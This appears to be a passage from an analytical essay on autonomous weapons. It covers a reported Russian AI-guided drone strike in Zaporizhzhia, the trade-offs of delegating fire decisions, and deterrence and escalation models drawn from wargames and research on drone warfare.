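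Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators believe that no operator was involved. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The wreckage the investigators examined, from this and other attacks, had cameras but no antennas for an operator's commands. They also found Jetson Orin modules, small computers that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The data on one module was unencrypted, so they could view its stored pictures of the terrain and the code showing which kinds of object the software had learned to attack.

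| What investigators found | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna and no radio signals | Nobody was steering the drone | It could have been following a fixed route to a fixed point |
| A Jetson Orin module | The drone could recognise objects on board | The same computer could have handled only navigation |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | It could find its way without satellites | Who or what chose the target |
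| Code listing kinds of target | The software could choose a target by itself | Whether it did so in this attack |

The investigators inferred from this that operators had picked the petrol station and left the exact point of impact, probably the propane tanks, to the software. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna alone would not prove this, but that the code rules out a simple pre-programmed flight. The Polish newspaper also quotes Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist in Kharkiv, who described a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track particular objects.

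The evidence makes it likely that software chose the final target, but it is incomplete and comes almost entirely from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, each with a module inside, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. According to Meduza, officials said the readable module came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider mentions modules only in the wreckage of other drones. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but this does not establish what software ran on it. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-guided Russian drones have reported killed Ukrainian civilians* adds that Russia has not acknowledged the strike.

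The strike was also probably not the first of its kind. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), said only that, if the findings hold up, it would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian drone. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* had already concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and kept developing it "despite resulting civilian casualties".

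A pilot with a working link might have seen the three people and saved them, or might have flown around the building and hit the propane tanks, possibly killing more. The deaths followed from a navigation failure, not from software misidentifying an object. They also followed from a decision, apparently made by people before take-off, to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city.

### How common these weapons are

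Most of the public estimates come from Beskrestnov. Three days before the strike, he wrote that Russia had begun deploying the AI Molniya "en masse" around Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026). By late October he spoke of dozens a day in that sector, UA.News reported in *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. He told Novyny.LIVE that Russia also uses AI in the V2U, the Lancet and some versions of the long-range Geran attack drone. He was describing camera-based navigation as well as target recognition, so some of these drones may navigate on their own without choosing their own targets.

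Even dozens of autonomous Molniyas a day would be a small share of the drones Russia fires. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia fired nearly 8,000 Molniya and Lancet drones at Ukraine's front*, reports that figure for a single week, based on the Ukrainian General Staff's count. If 50 autonomous Molniyas flew around Zaporizhzhia each day, they would make up 350 of the week's nearly 8,000 drones, or about 4%. The share could be higher if they also fly in other sectors.

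Ukraine widely uses automatic lock-on and is testing full autonomy. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told The Times that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a test nicknamed "Terminator" that gave the machine the final decision. These trials are very few compared with the 435,700 strike missions that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces flew between September and November, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). As of late 2026, people probably still choose the target in the great majority of drone strikes on both sides.

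### Missiles that leave no time to decide

Navies gave up human approval of individual shots long before anyone put neural networks on drones, because the curve of the earth hides a sea-skimming missile until it is close. A radar *h* metres above the water can detect a missile flying at *m* metres from roughly 4.1 × (√*h* + √*m*) kilometres away. For a radar at 15 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is about 25 kilometres.

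At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile covers 25 kilometres in about 83 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it takes about 28. The crew has less time than that to decide. Suppose the radar and computer take 10 seconds to confirm what they are tracking, the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, and the ship's interceptor flies at 600 metres a second.

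| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it would hit the ship | 83 s | 28 s |
| Time until it is 5 km away | 67 s | 22 s |
| Left after 10 s to confirm the track | 57 s | 12 s |
| Left after 8 s of interceptor flight | 48 s | 4 s |

In 48 seconds an officer can send an identification query, compare the track with known flights and call another ship. Four seconds is long enough to press a button but too short to find a reason not to. Requiring approval for each shot against the faster missile would therefore delay the response without adding much judgement.

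Detecting the missile earlier can restore some of the time. A radar on a helicopter at 1,000 metres could in principle see it from nearly 140 kilometres away, which gives about two and a half minutes' warning even at the higher speed. Like the glass fibre, the helicopter costs money and isn't always available.

Cities are beginning to face similar speeds. The Bulgarian site Actualno reports Beskrestnov's claim that the new Geran-5 reaches 1,000 kilometres an hour. At that speed it would cover 25 kilometres in 90 seconds, while an older Geran flying at 300 kilometres an hour needs five minutes. On 2 December Russia sent 29 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in five hours. The Ukrainian air force said most resembled the Geran-5, which it compares to a cruise missile, according to UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026).

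Besides switching the system on and off, people on the ship can set which directions it covers, and how fast, low and directly something must approach before the system fires. Poorly chosen criteria can kill the wrong people, as happened to the Tornado's crew in 2003. Speed alone is a poor criterion, since an airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second, not much slower than a Geran-5.

Defenders face real pressure to act quickly, but speed rarely justifies delegating an attack on a stationary target to a machine. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that machines decide in microseconds while human control can take minutes, hours or days. That difference matters little when the target is a warehouse and more when it is a vehicle about to drive into a tunnel, though a pilot can often handle that case too.

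### Fifty drones and one operator

Suppose 50 drones are approaching and one operator must approve each interception. At 15 seconds per drone, the operator needs 12.5 minutes. If all the drones will arrive in five minutes, the operator can approve only 20 interceptions, and the other 30 drones get through. Three operators could handle the whole group in that time. If the drones will arrive in 90 seconds, each operator can approve only six interceptions, so the defenders need nine operators.

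How closely the drones bunch together matters more than how many arrive in a day. Russia launched more than 1,600 Molniyas on 30 October. At 15 seconds each, one person would need more than 6 hours and 40 minutes to check them all, and a small team working in shifts could do it if the drones arrived evenly. But an attacker has strong reason to send many at once.

Autonomy on one side adds to the pressure to automate on the other. A jammer can stop every radio-controlled drone in range without anyone judging each one. When the attacker removes the radio link, the defender has to assign an interceptor to shoot down each drone. Ukraine brought down its first Russian AI Molniya this way. Because the drone no longer needed a pilot, Ukrainian crews had more individual decisions to make, and more reason to automate them.

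Attackers are often short of pilots. CSIS reports that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, across civilian and military work. Beskrestnov fears that Russia could launch a thousand drones that all search for targets on their own. If one person spent 15 seconds approving each drone's attack, the approvals would take more than four hours, which is longer than many small drones can fly.

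A commander can still approve such a group as a whole by setting its size, its area and what it may attack. The commander could study the area for the 12.5 minutes that 50 separate approvals would have taken, which may be a better use of the time if little there is likely to change. But any mistake in the target profile would apply to all 50 drones. To limit that risk, the commander could send five first, watch the results through a reconnaissance drone and launch the rest only if the five hit the right targets.

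### Whether limits set in advance are enough

Defenders of delegation can reply that people still exercise judgement, only earlier. When they restrict where a weapon operates, for how long and against what, they decide which attacks are acceptable, and the software carries out those decisions. A rough test of this argument is the expected number of wrongful attacks, *N* × *q*, where *N* is the number of civilian objects the weapon examines while it is active and *q* is the chance that it attacks each one. Limits on area and duration reduce *N*, and a limit on the type of target reduces *q* if civilian objects look different from the permitted targets.

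For a ship on the open sea, both the number of civilian aircraft within range and the share of them that the system mistakes for missiles can be very small. If two came within range each hour and the system mistook one in a thousand for a missile, it would fire wrongly about once in 500 hours of being switched on. The crew can reduce this further by leaving it off except during an attack. The profile separates missiles from civilian aircraft well because no airliner flies at a ship at a height of 5 metres. The reply is right in this case, and giving a person four seconds to approve fire at each missile would be a worse safeguard than the limits.

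The limits protect civilians much less when a drone searches for targets among them. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov describes telling a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees. In an industrial district with 40 warehouses, two of which hold ammunition, even software that recognised warehouses perfectly would have a 95% chance of attacking a civilian one, if each was equally likely to come first. Recognising warehouses more accurately wouldn't help, because the software can't see what is inside them. Beskrestnov's other example, a drone that follows a railway line until it finds a locomotive, has the same problem, because the train may be carrying shells or passengers.

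The military analyst Rob Lee says that automatic target recognition still makes many errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026).

A limit on area also works only if the weapon can determine its position accurately. Suppose a commander confines a drone to a barracks and the 200 metres around it. If jamming disrupts satellite navigation and smoke or snow hides the landmarks, the drone may search a housing estate while its software still places it inside the boundary. A time limit is more robust because a clock doesn't need a signal. But if a drone searches until its fuel runs out, its fuel supply is the only time limit.

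The Zaporizhzhia strike exposes a different weakness. If the investigators are right, tight limits confined the software to one petrol station, and probably to its propane tanks, with little time to search. People had decided nearly everything, and they chose to attack a place where civilians buy fuel. Whatever legal standard of control applies, limits set in advance can preserve a commander's control over a weapon without making the commander more careful about whom it kills.

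### The fear of being slower

Azhnyuk says his drones are no more likely to rebel than a warehouse full of artillery shells, and his staff stress that people select the targets. But he also argues that if Russia uses AI to make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to use it in defence, "we've lost", which suggests that people who prefer human approval may still expect to abandon it.

In a simple model of how this happens, two sides each decide whether to keep human approval or delegate, and each rates the outcomes on a scale from 1 to 4.

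| | The other side keeps approval | The other side delegates |
|---|---|---|
| We keep approval | 4 | 1 |
| We delegate | 3 | 2 |

Both sides like mutual restraint best, and the worst outcome for each is to be the only one that waits for an operator. Let *p* be the probability that the other side delegates. Keeping approval is worth 4 − 3*p* on average, and delegating is worth 3 − *p*, so delegating is better whenever *p* is above one half. Each side will therefore give up mutual restraint if it thinks the other is more likely than not to delegate. If a side valued a one-sided advantage above mutual restraint, it would delegate whatever it expected the other to do.

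Neither side can easily reassure the other. A drone that tracks a target its pilot chose can carry the same camera and cheap computer as one that chooses its own target, and a software update could turn one into the other. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia needed wreckage and readable code to tell them apart. The AI Molniya that Ukraine shot down had a separate explosive circuit to destroy it if anyone opened the cover, which makes such inspection harder.

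Each side also has recent evidence that the other is moving toward autonomous weapons. Russia can read about Ukraine's trials in Crimea, and Ukraine has recovered Russian drones without antennas. Beskrestnov thinks that Ukraine was the first to use AI to search for targets, but that Russia put it on a cheap drone and spread it along the front much faster. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year.

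The numbers in the model depend on how much delegation helps, which people under pressure may overestimate. For a ship facing fast missiles, the benefit is large, and being the only side to insist on human approval could mean losing the ship. For a drone looking for warehouses, the benefit is smaller, because delegation saves pilots and defeats jammers but wastes warheads on the wrong buildings. An army that cares little about hitting civilians will not see much of that waste as a drawback.

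Waiting can also leave a side short of data. Russia flew dozens of jet-powered drones over Ukraine in daylight in late 2026, although they are more effective at night. Analysts warned that the purpose was to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). Beskrestnov says Russian channels offer money for videos of drone strikes, and he believes the footage helps engineers study how well the drones' visual navigation works.

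## Deterrence between states that field autonomous weapons

According to step 3, fear of retaliation restrains the people who command autonomous weapons. Whether it does so in conventional (non-nuclear) war depends partly on the losses retaliation would cause, which machines can reduce.

### When an attack looks worthwhile

Suppose a leader would gain *G* from an attack that went unpunished and lose *C* if the victim retaliated. If *p* is the chance of punishment, the leader attacks when

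(1 − *p*)*G* − *pC* > 0.

Suppose *G* is 10, *C* is 40 and *p* is 0.3. The left side is then 7 − 12 = −5, so the leader does not attack. If machines replace most of the soldiers whom retaliation would have killed, *C* might fall to 15. The left side is then 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, so the leader attacks, although *G* and *p* have not changed. An attack is worthwhile whenever *p* is below *G* / (*G* + *C*). The fall in *C* raises this threshold from 20% to 40%, so the victim has to make retaliation look twice as likely to deter an attack.

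In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers makes it politically easier to start a war, so rivals of similar strength will fight more "low intensity" conflicts, any of which could grow. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect the political effect to be greatest in democracies. A dictator who was never much concerned about losing soldiers has less reason to change his decisions when robots replace them.

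But soldiers' lives are only one part of *C*. Retaliation can also destroy ports, power stations or the leader's own headquarters, and a robot army protects these only if it can stop the attack. If the victim can threaten another 25 in such losses, *C* is back at 40 and the leader holds back. So punishment that reaches leaders or cities can still deter a state whose army is made up entirely of robots.

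A bigger threat can deter less if it is less credible. If the victim of a minor raid threatened to cause a loss of 60, the raider might see only a 10% chance of the victim doing it. The expected loss would then be 6, and a raid that gains 9 would still be worth 9 − 6 = +3. Deliberately bombing a city's residents would also be a war crime, which gives the raider another reason to doubt that a government would do it over a few drones.

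The model sets the value of holding back at zero, which leaves out the risk that the rival will strike first. If a leader sees a 20% chance of a first strike that would cause a loss of 30, waiting is worth −6, and an attack worth −5 looks like the better choice, even with *C* at 40. Crisis stability means that neither side has this kind of reason to strike first. The model also assumes that someone chose to attack, that the victim can find out who it was, and that an unpunished attack succeeds.

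### A conflict over the Senkaku Islands

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the scenario, China faced the United States and its allies, including Japan and South Korea, and all of them had already deployed large numbers of AI systems. Junichi Fukuda describes the moves in an article for the Japan-based Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

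1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central decision-support system. This had little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
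3. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
5. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
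6. China fired missiles at both fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew. China declared victory. The American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the moves above suggest that there were other causes too. Fukuda emphasises that the Americans could not understand what China's AI was trying to achieve, and that China's side found it easy to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft. The first killing came after Japan and the United States decided that they had put up with enough, and was not an automatic response by a machine.

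RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. An invader of West Berlin might have expected a weaker American response to the destruction of drones than to an attack on a brigade. Yet RAND also found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Perhaps allies can still feel protected by drones even if enemies are less afraid to attack them.

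Players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve, as Sacks had suggested a state might. This signal would be harder to send outside a game because, as Altmann and Sauer point out, an autonomous weapon can look identical to a remotely controlled one.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article also reports RAND's view that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are in the line of fire, as was mostly true of Japan and the United States in the game. RAND considers escalation most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, which was closer to China's position. But China's riskier arrangement let it choose when to escalate, while the other side mostly reacted. A state that wanted to win might therefore prefer the arrangement that makes escalation more likely.

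RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. One game shows that a sequence of events is conceivable, but other players might have ignored the destroyer or protested about the cargo ship. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticizes the literature on AI and "flash wars" for relying on games like this, which can offer perspective but do not test a hypothesis.

In 2023 CSIS ran an experiment in which 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening a small ally. The rival followed a script and escalated in every round. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how advanced the rival's AI was. In the first round, the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. Over 60% of players in each group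 combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and none relied on military measures alone.

The result is evidence against the idea that the mere presence of AI makes leaders aggressive. But with 29 players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. People also made every decision for Green State, with time to discuss it, so the experiment did not test what happens when weapons respond to each other before anyone can discuss what to do.

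### When nobody was on board

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether people respond differently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to Katunia, an invented country that had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a crewed plane, and that all four people on board had died.

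| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Teams that lost a drone proposed measures such as a protest at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. They joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But the teams that chose strikes tried to limit them. One picked aircraft hangars, hoping to kill few people, and another settled on a single missile launcher.

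Only seven teams took part, but all three in the crewed-aircraft group chose strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance of all three being in the crewed group would be 1 in 35, or about 3%. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

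Some real incidents follow the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million. President Trump pointed out that nobody was aboard, and the United States answered with a cyberattack. The price of that drone makes it less likely that the teams stayed calm only because a Predator is cheap.

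Apart from its small size, the experiment was limited because the players were all American, the opponent could not respond, and the drones had human pilots on the ground. The use of remote pilots may not matter much for losses, since states should accept the loss of an autonomous drone at least as readily. But the study measured how states react to losing a machine. If the machine kills people before it is lost, their government also has to consider those deaths, whether or not the machine had a pilot aboard.

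### More incidents, milder responses

A state that loses only a machine has less reason to retaliate, but it is also more willing to send a machine somewhere dangerous because no pilot is at risk. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes the claim in Lin-Greenberg's later book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Governments can use them to probe a border or harass a ship when sending a pilot would be too risky, and they can do so without escalating further.

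Whether replacing crewed aircraft with drones makes war less likely depends on how many more incidents there are. Suppose two rivals shoot down a total of two of each other's crewed aircraft a year, and each shootdown has a 15% chance of leading to serious fighting. The expected number of serious clashes is 0.3 a year. If they switch to drones and the chance drops to 3%, ten shootdowns a year would produce the same expected number. Twenty would double it to 0.6, even though each shootdown is less likely to escalate.

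A state that expects a mild response to shooting down a drone also has less reason to hold fire, and Lin-Greenberg reports a further wargame in which players were more prone to shoot down drones. He still expects drones to limit escalation overall, but he also expects states to lose patience when losses mount, sooner if their fleets are small. One of his teams threatened to use force if Katunia shot down another drone.

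This helps reconcile his results with RAND's game. His teams dealt with one loss, while the American and Japanese players dealt with several and eventually sank a crewed submarine. A state that has shot down nine drones without consequences may conclude that it can safely shoot down a tenth, and escalate inadvertently because its rival has been keeping count of the losses.

### Faster than anyone can intervene

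Altmann and Sauer describe how a war could start without a leader making even that kind of misjudgement. Two states in a serious crisis have deployed drone swarms close to each other. The drones in each swarm coordinate their own movements, and the software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of attack, because drones that wait may not survive to fire. Then a sensor mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a drone makes a sudden move. In response, one side's software may take evasive action or fire. If it fires, the other side's software detects a real shot and fires back. Each side now has real evidence that the other is attacking, and discovering the original mistake would no longer be enough to stop them.

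Neither state can properly rehearse how its weapons would interact with its opponent's, since it would need the opponent's software. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, adds that a state may not know when its own weapons would fire first. They might malfunction or adopt a strategy of pre-emptive attack that no commander foresaw. Making them perfectly predictable would reduce this risk but also make them easier to beat.

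Whether an exchange of fire grows depends on how strongly each side responds. In a simple model, one side fires a shot by mistake, and each side then fires two shots for every one it receives. After ten rounds, one side is firing 1,024 shots, and if a round takes three seconds, this happens within half a minute. If one side instead fires only one shot for every four it receives, while the other still doubles, the number of shots halves over each full cycle and the exchange dies out. One side's restraint can therefore stop the escalation, but only if it outweighs the other side's aggression, and the restrained side may lose many of its drones in the process.

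Altmann and Sauer argue that interactions between algorithms already get out of control in civilian life. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers stepped in. A more serious case was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices in New York collapsed and high-speed computer trading played an essential part. "Circuit breakers", rules that suspend trading when prices move too far, stopped the crash from spreading.

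The comparison is partly right because traders, like armies, keep their algorithms secret and let them respond to each other faster than people can follow. Market designers also had a strong interest in preventing a crash and still failed. Leys is more careful about the cause, saying only that critics have accused trading algorithms of starting such crashes by getting locked into a cycle of selling.

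Other differences make war look more dangerous than trading. A stock exchange can halt everyone's trading at once, but no authority above two hostile states can switch off both their swarms. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most distorted trades after the flash crash, whereas a missile strike on a ship cannot be undone. According to Altmann and Sauer, small crashes and interventions happen daily in markets, so regulators have plenty of cases to learn from. Armies have had no comparable practice with opposing swarms.

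In some ways, though, war is easier to slow down than trading. A trading program is built to trade in response to prices, whereas a weapon can hold fire by default. Its designers could require it to move away from a suspected threat, or to fire only after a drone in its own group has come under fire. Such rules act as a circuit breaker that one state can adopt without its rival's agreement. A state will be reluctant to use them if it thinks that losing the first few seconds means losing the battle. The flash crash therefore shows that fast algorithms can produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is weak evidence of how often armies would let that happen.

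CSIS doubts that they would. It argues that no senior leader is likely to hand every decision to an algorithm, and that software trained on past crises would rate war as improbable, because most crises do not lead to one. This is a reasonable point about software that advises a government, but a swarm's control program has the narrower task of determining whether an object approaching at high speed is attacking. Its designers may well have programmed it to assume so during a crisis.

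Autonomous weapons could also make wars harder to stop. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the RAND report, worries in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) about weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity. If one side reduces its attacks to make room for talks, such weapons might use the lull to advance. CNAS (2021), a report from the American think tank Center for a New American Security, likewise warns that leaders who hand control to machines to keep pace may find it harder to end a war. Cold War officers had 10 to 30 minutes to check false alarms about ballistic missiles, but a swarm's operators might not even have time to read the alert.

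### Accidents that no threat can prevent

Nobody chooses a malfunction, so raising *C* from 40 to 400 does not make one less likely. Suppose two automated forces meet 20 times during a crisis, with a 1% risk each time that one of them fires by mistake. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Over 100 meetings, it would be about 63%.

The calculation assumes that the meetings are independent. If the accidents all come from one flaw, such as software that misreads a low sun, the forces might meet safely for weeks and then misfire several evenings in a row. At the same average accident rate, they would be more likely to get through the crisis without an accident, but a cluster of accidents would look much more like an attack.

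Fear of retaliation can still help indirectly, by persuading leaders to test their software or keep their forces apart. If keeping forces apart limits them to five meetings, the 18% risk falls to about 5%. If testing reduces the risk to 0.1% per meeting, the total over 20 meetings falls to about 2%. States can also agree on how their machines should behave when they meet. Breaking Defense describes a tabletop game, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, about American and Chinese uncrewed vessels and aircraft in the Pacific. The game's report recommended that Washington lead on rules for avoiding collisions, and participants saw a case for acting even if China did not agree to new protocols.

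Threats of retaliation can make an accident worse. If a government has publicly promised to retaliate tenfold for any attack and a rival's weapon fires by mistake, it must either break its promise or start a war. It could instead promise to retaliate only for deliberate attacks, but its rival could then claim that a deliberate attack was a malfunction.

### Attackers who hide or have little to lose

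Punishment also requires knowing whom to punish. The chance of punishment, *p*, is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker multiplied by the chance that it then retaliates. If these are 60% and 50%, *p* is 0.3, as in the first example. If an uncrewed weapon reduces the chance of identification to 20%, *p* falls to 0.1. With *C* still at 40, the attack's value rises from −5 to 9 − 4 = +5. Hiding the attacker accounts for 8 points of this increase, and replacing the soldiers accounts for the other 2.

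Underwater weapons are the clearest candidates for attacks that are hard to trace. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes long-range uncrewed underwater vehicles as cheap, expendable and "less attributable" than crewed submersibles. Its study assumed people could launch them from the back of a truck or drop them from a ship or aircraft. They are slower and easier to destroy than an attack submarine and cannot stay out as long, but none of this matters much to someone who wants to damage one cable or tanker without admitting it.

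The wreckage of an autonomous weapon may not identify its owner if the attacker uses commercial computers, as Russia has in Ukraine, and encrypts the code. There was no serious doubt about who was attacking in that war, but in peacetime a victim with three suspects might punish nobody or punish the wrong one. A fourth party might attack in the hope that the victim would punish one of those three instead.

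Uncertainty can also help prevent escalation. Lin-Greenberg notes that a government can conceal the loss of a drone more easily than the death or capture of a pilot. Leaders are under less pressure to respond to an incident if the public never hears of it. A government can no longer conceal the incident once the attack kills people in a harbour.

When an armed group attacks, the victim may know exactly who did it and still have little to threaten. If *G* is 10 and the group has only 5 to lose, it will attack unless the chance of punishment is above 67%. Few governments can make punishment that likely against people who live in hiding, and some attackers want to die. But a group that governs a city has offices, income and supporters to protect, and if a group depends on a foreign government for its weapons, the victim can threaten that government.

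Researchers disagree about how many groups will obtain these weapons. Altmann and Sauer point out that Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic State had all used armed drones by 2017. They add that software is easy to copy and that a group willing to kill indiscriminately can accept crude target recognition. Leys doubts that advanced autonomous weapons will spread like the Kalashnikov rifle, because they are complicated and becoming more so. Both views can be right, since a cheap drone that dives at anything that moves could be used to attack a crowd even though it would not defeat an air force.

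### Making the attack fail

Deterrence by denial is more useful against such attackers, because a defender does not need to know who sent a drone to shoot it down. To model this, let *s* be the chance that the attack achieves its aim. The leader then compares (1 − *p*)*sG* with *pC*. With *C* lowered to 15 by machines, an attack certain to succeed was worth +2.5. If a better defence cuts the chance of success to 50%, the attack is worth 3.5 − 4.5 = −1, and the leader holds back again. Even attackers who expect no punishment lose whatever they send, so an attack that usually fails can be a waste of money.

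Defence planners make this case for autonomous weapons most often about Taiwan. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that American forces need fully autonomous weapons there, because jamming could cut them off from their operators, and that the weapons should be cheap enough to lose. Geography supports the argument, because an invader has to cross the sea in large ships full of soldiers, while the defender can hide small drones along the coast. If China's leaders expect most of the ships to sink, they have a reason not to invade, whether or not anyone promises to retaliate.

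Numbers may matter more than quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a RAND analysis that uses a mathematical model from around the First World War to pit 300 superb autonomous jets against 950 cheaper drones. The figures match Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If each jet is nine times as effective as a drone, the jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win.

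The margin is narrow, since 900 drones would only draw and 850 would lose. The law also assumes that every drone can find and shoot at an enemy from the start, which jamming, distance and bad weather would often prevent. But it explains why a defender might buy many cheap weapons instead of a few excellent ones.

Drones can also deter attacks through surveillance. Lin-Greenberg describes a proposal by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim for "deterrence by detection", in which drones spot an army preparing to attack, so the defender can get ready and the attacker cannot count on surprise. Other uses of AI can make deterrence harder. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the American military use AI for deception as well as for mass. Decoys and hidden launchers make a defence harder to destroy, but a defence can't deter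 an attacker that doesn't know about it. The defender therefore has to reveal enough to discourage an attack without showing the attacker where to aim.

The main objection is that a swarm that can stop an invasion can often start one. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to encourage surprise attacks because they spare soldiers, cost little and can come from many directions at once. If two states have 100 equal drones each and one destroys 30 of the other's on the ground, under the square law it can expect to win with about 71 left (the square root of 100² − 70²). If it waits, it may be the one with 70. If the drones were spread out so that a surprise attack destroyed only five, the attacker could expect to finish the battle with only about 31 of its 100 drones, which makes attacking much less tempting. The way states store their drones can therefore make a crisis more or less stable, and cheap,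 small drones are easier to scatter than jets that need a runway.

Denial can also frighten a nuclear power. In a scenario set around 2030, RAND's Laird imagines Russia invading part of the Baltic region and NATO sending swarms against the air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea. NATO considers this an ordinary step towards expelling the invaders, but Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same radars and command networks, so Russia's leaders may conclude that NATO is preparing to disarm them. They would then have a reason to use nuclear weapons while they still could, or to arrange in advance for a machine to retaliate if they were killed.

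## Handing retaliation to a machine

A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders can arrange for retaliation to go ahead without them. This can also make an enemy believe threats that no sensible leader would carry out, for the same reason that switching a weapon to autonomous operation can signal resolve.

### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling observes that governments sometimes bluff, and sometimes make a threat sincerely and then change their minds. Nobody doubted that Britain would defend its own beaches, but going to war with Germany over Poland was a choice, so an enemy could hope that Britain would decide against it. Nuclear threats are even harder to believe, because carrying one out may destroy the country that made it. The political scientists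 Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that the French president Charles de Gaulle doubted whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

One remedy is commitment, which Schelling uses to mean giving up the freedom to back down. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, which leaves the decision to the other driver. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried something similar in 1959 when he warned that if the West sent in tanks, "Our rockets will fly automatically" (quoted in Athenarium from Schelling's book). He was probably bluffing, since the Soviet government did not decide to develop its best-known automatic system until 1974.

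Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance", a phrase he used as a chapter title in *The Strategy of Conflict*. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers roped together and arguing at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can step closer to the edge, where anyone might slip.

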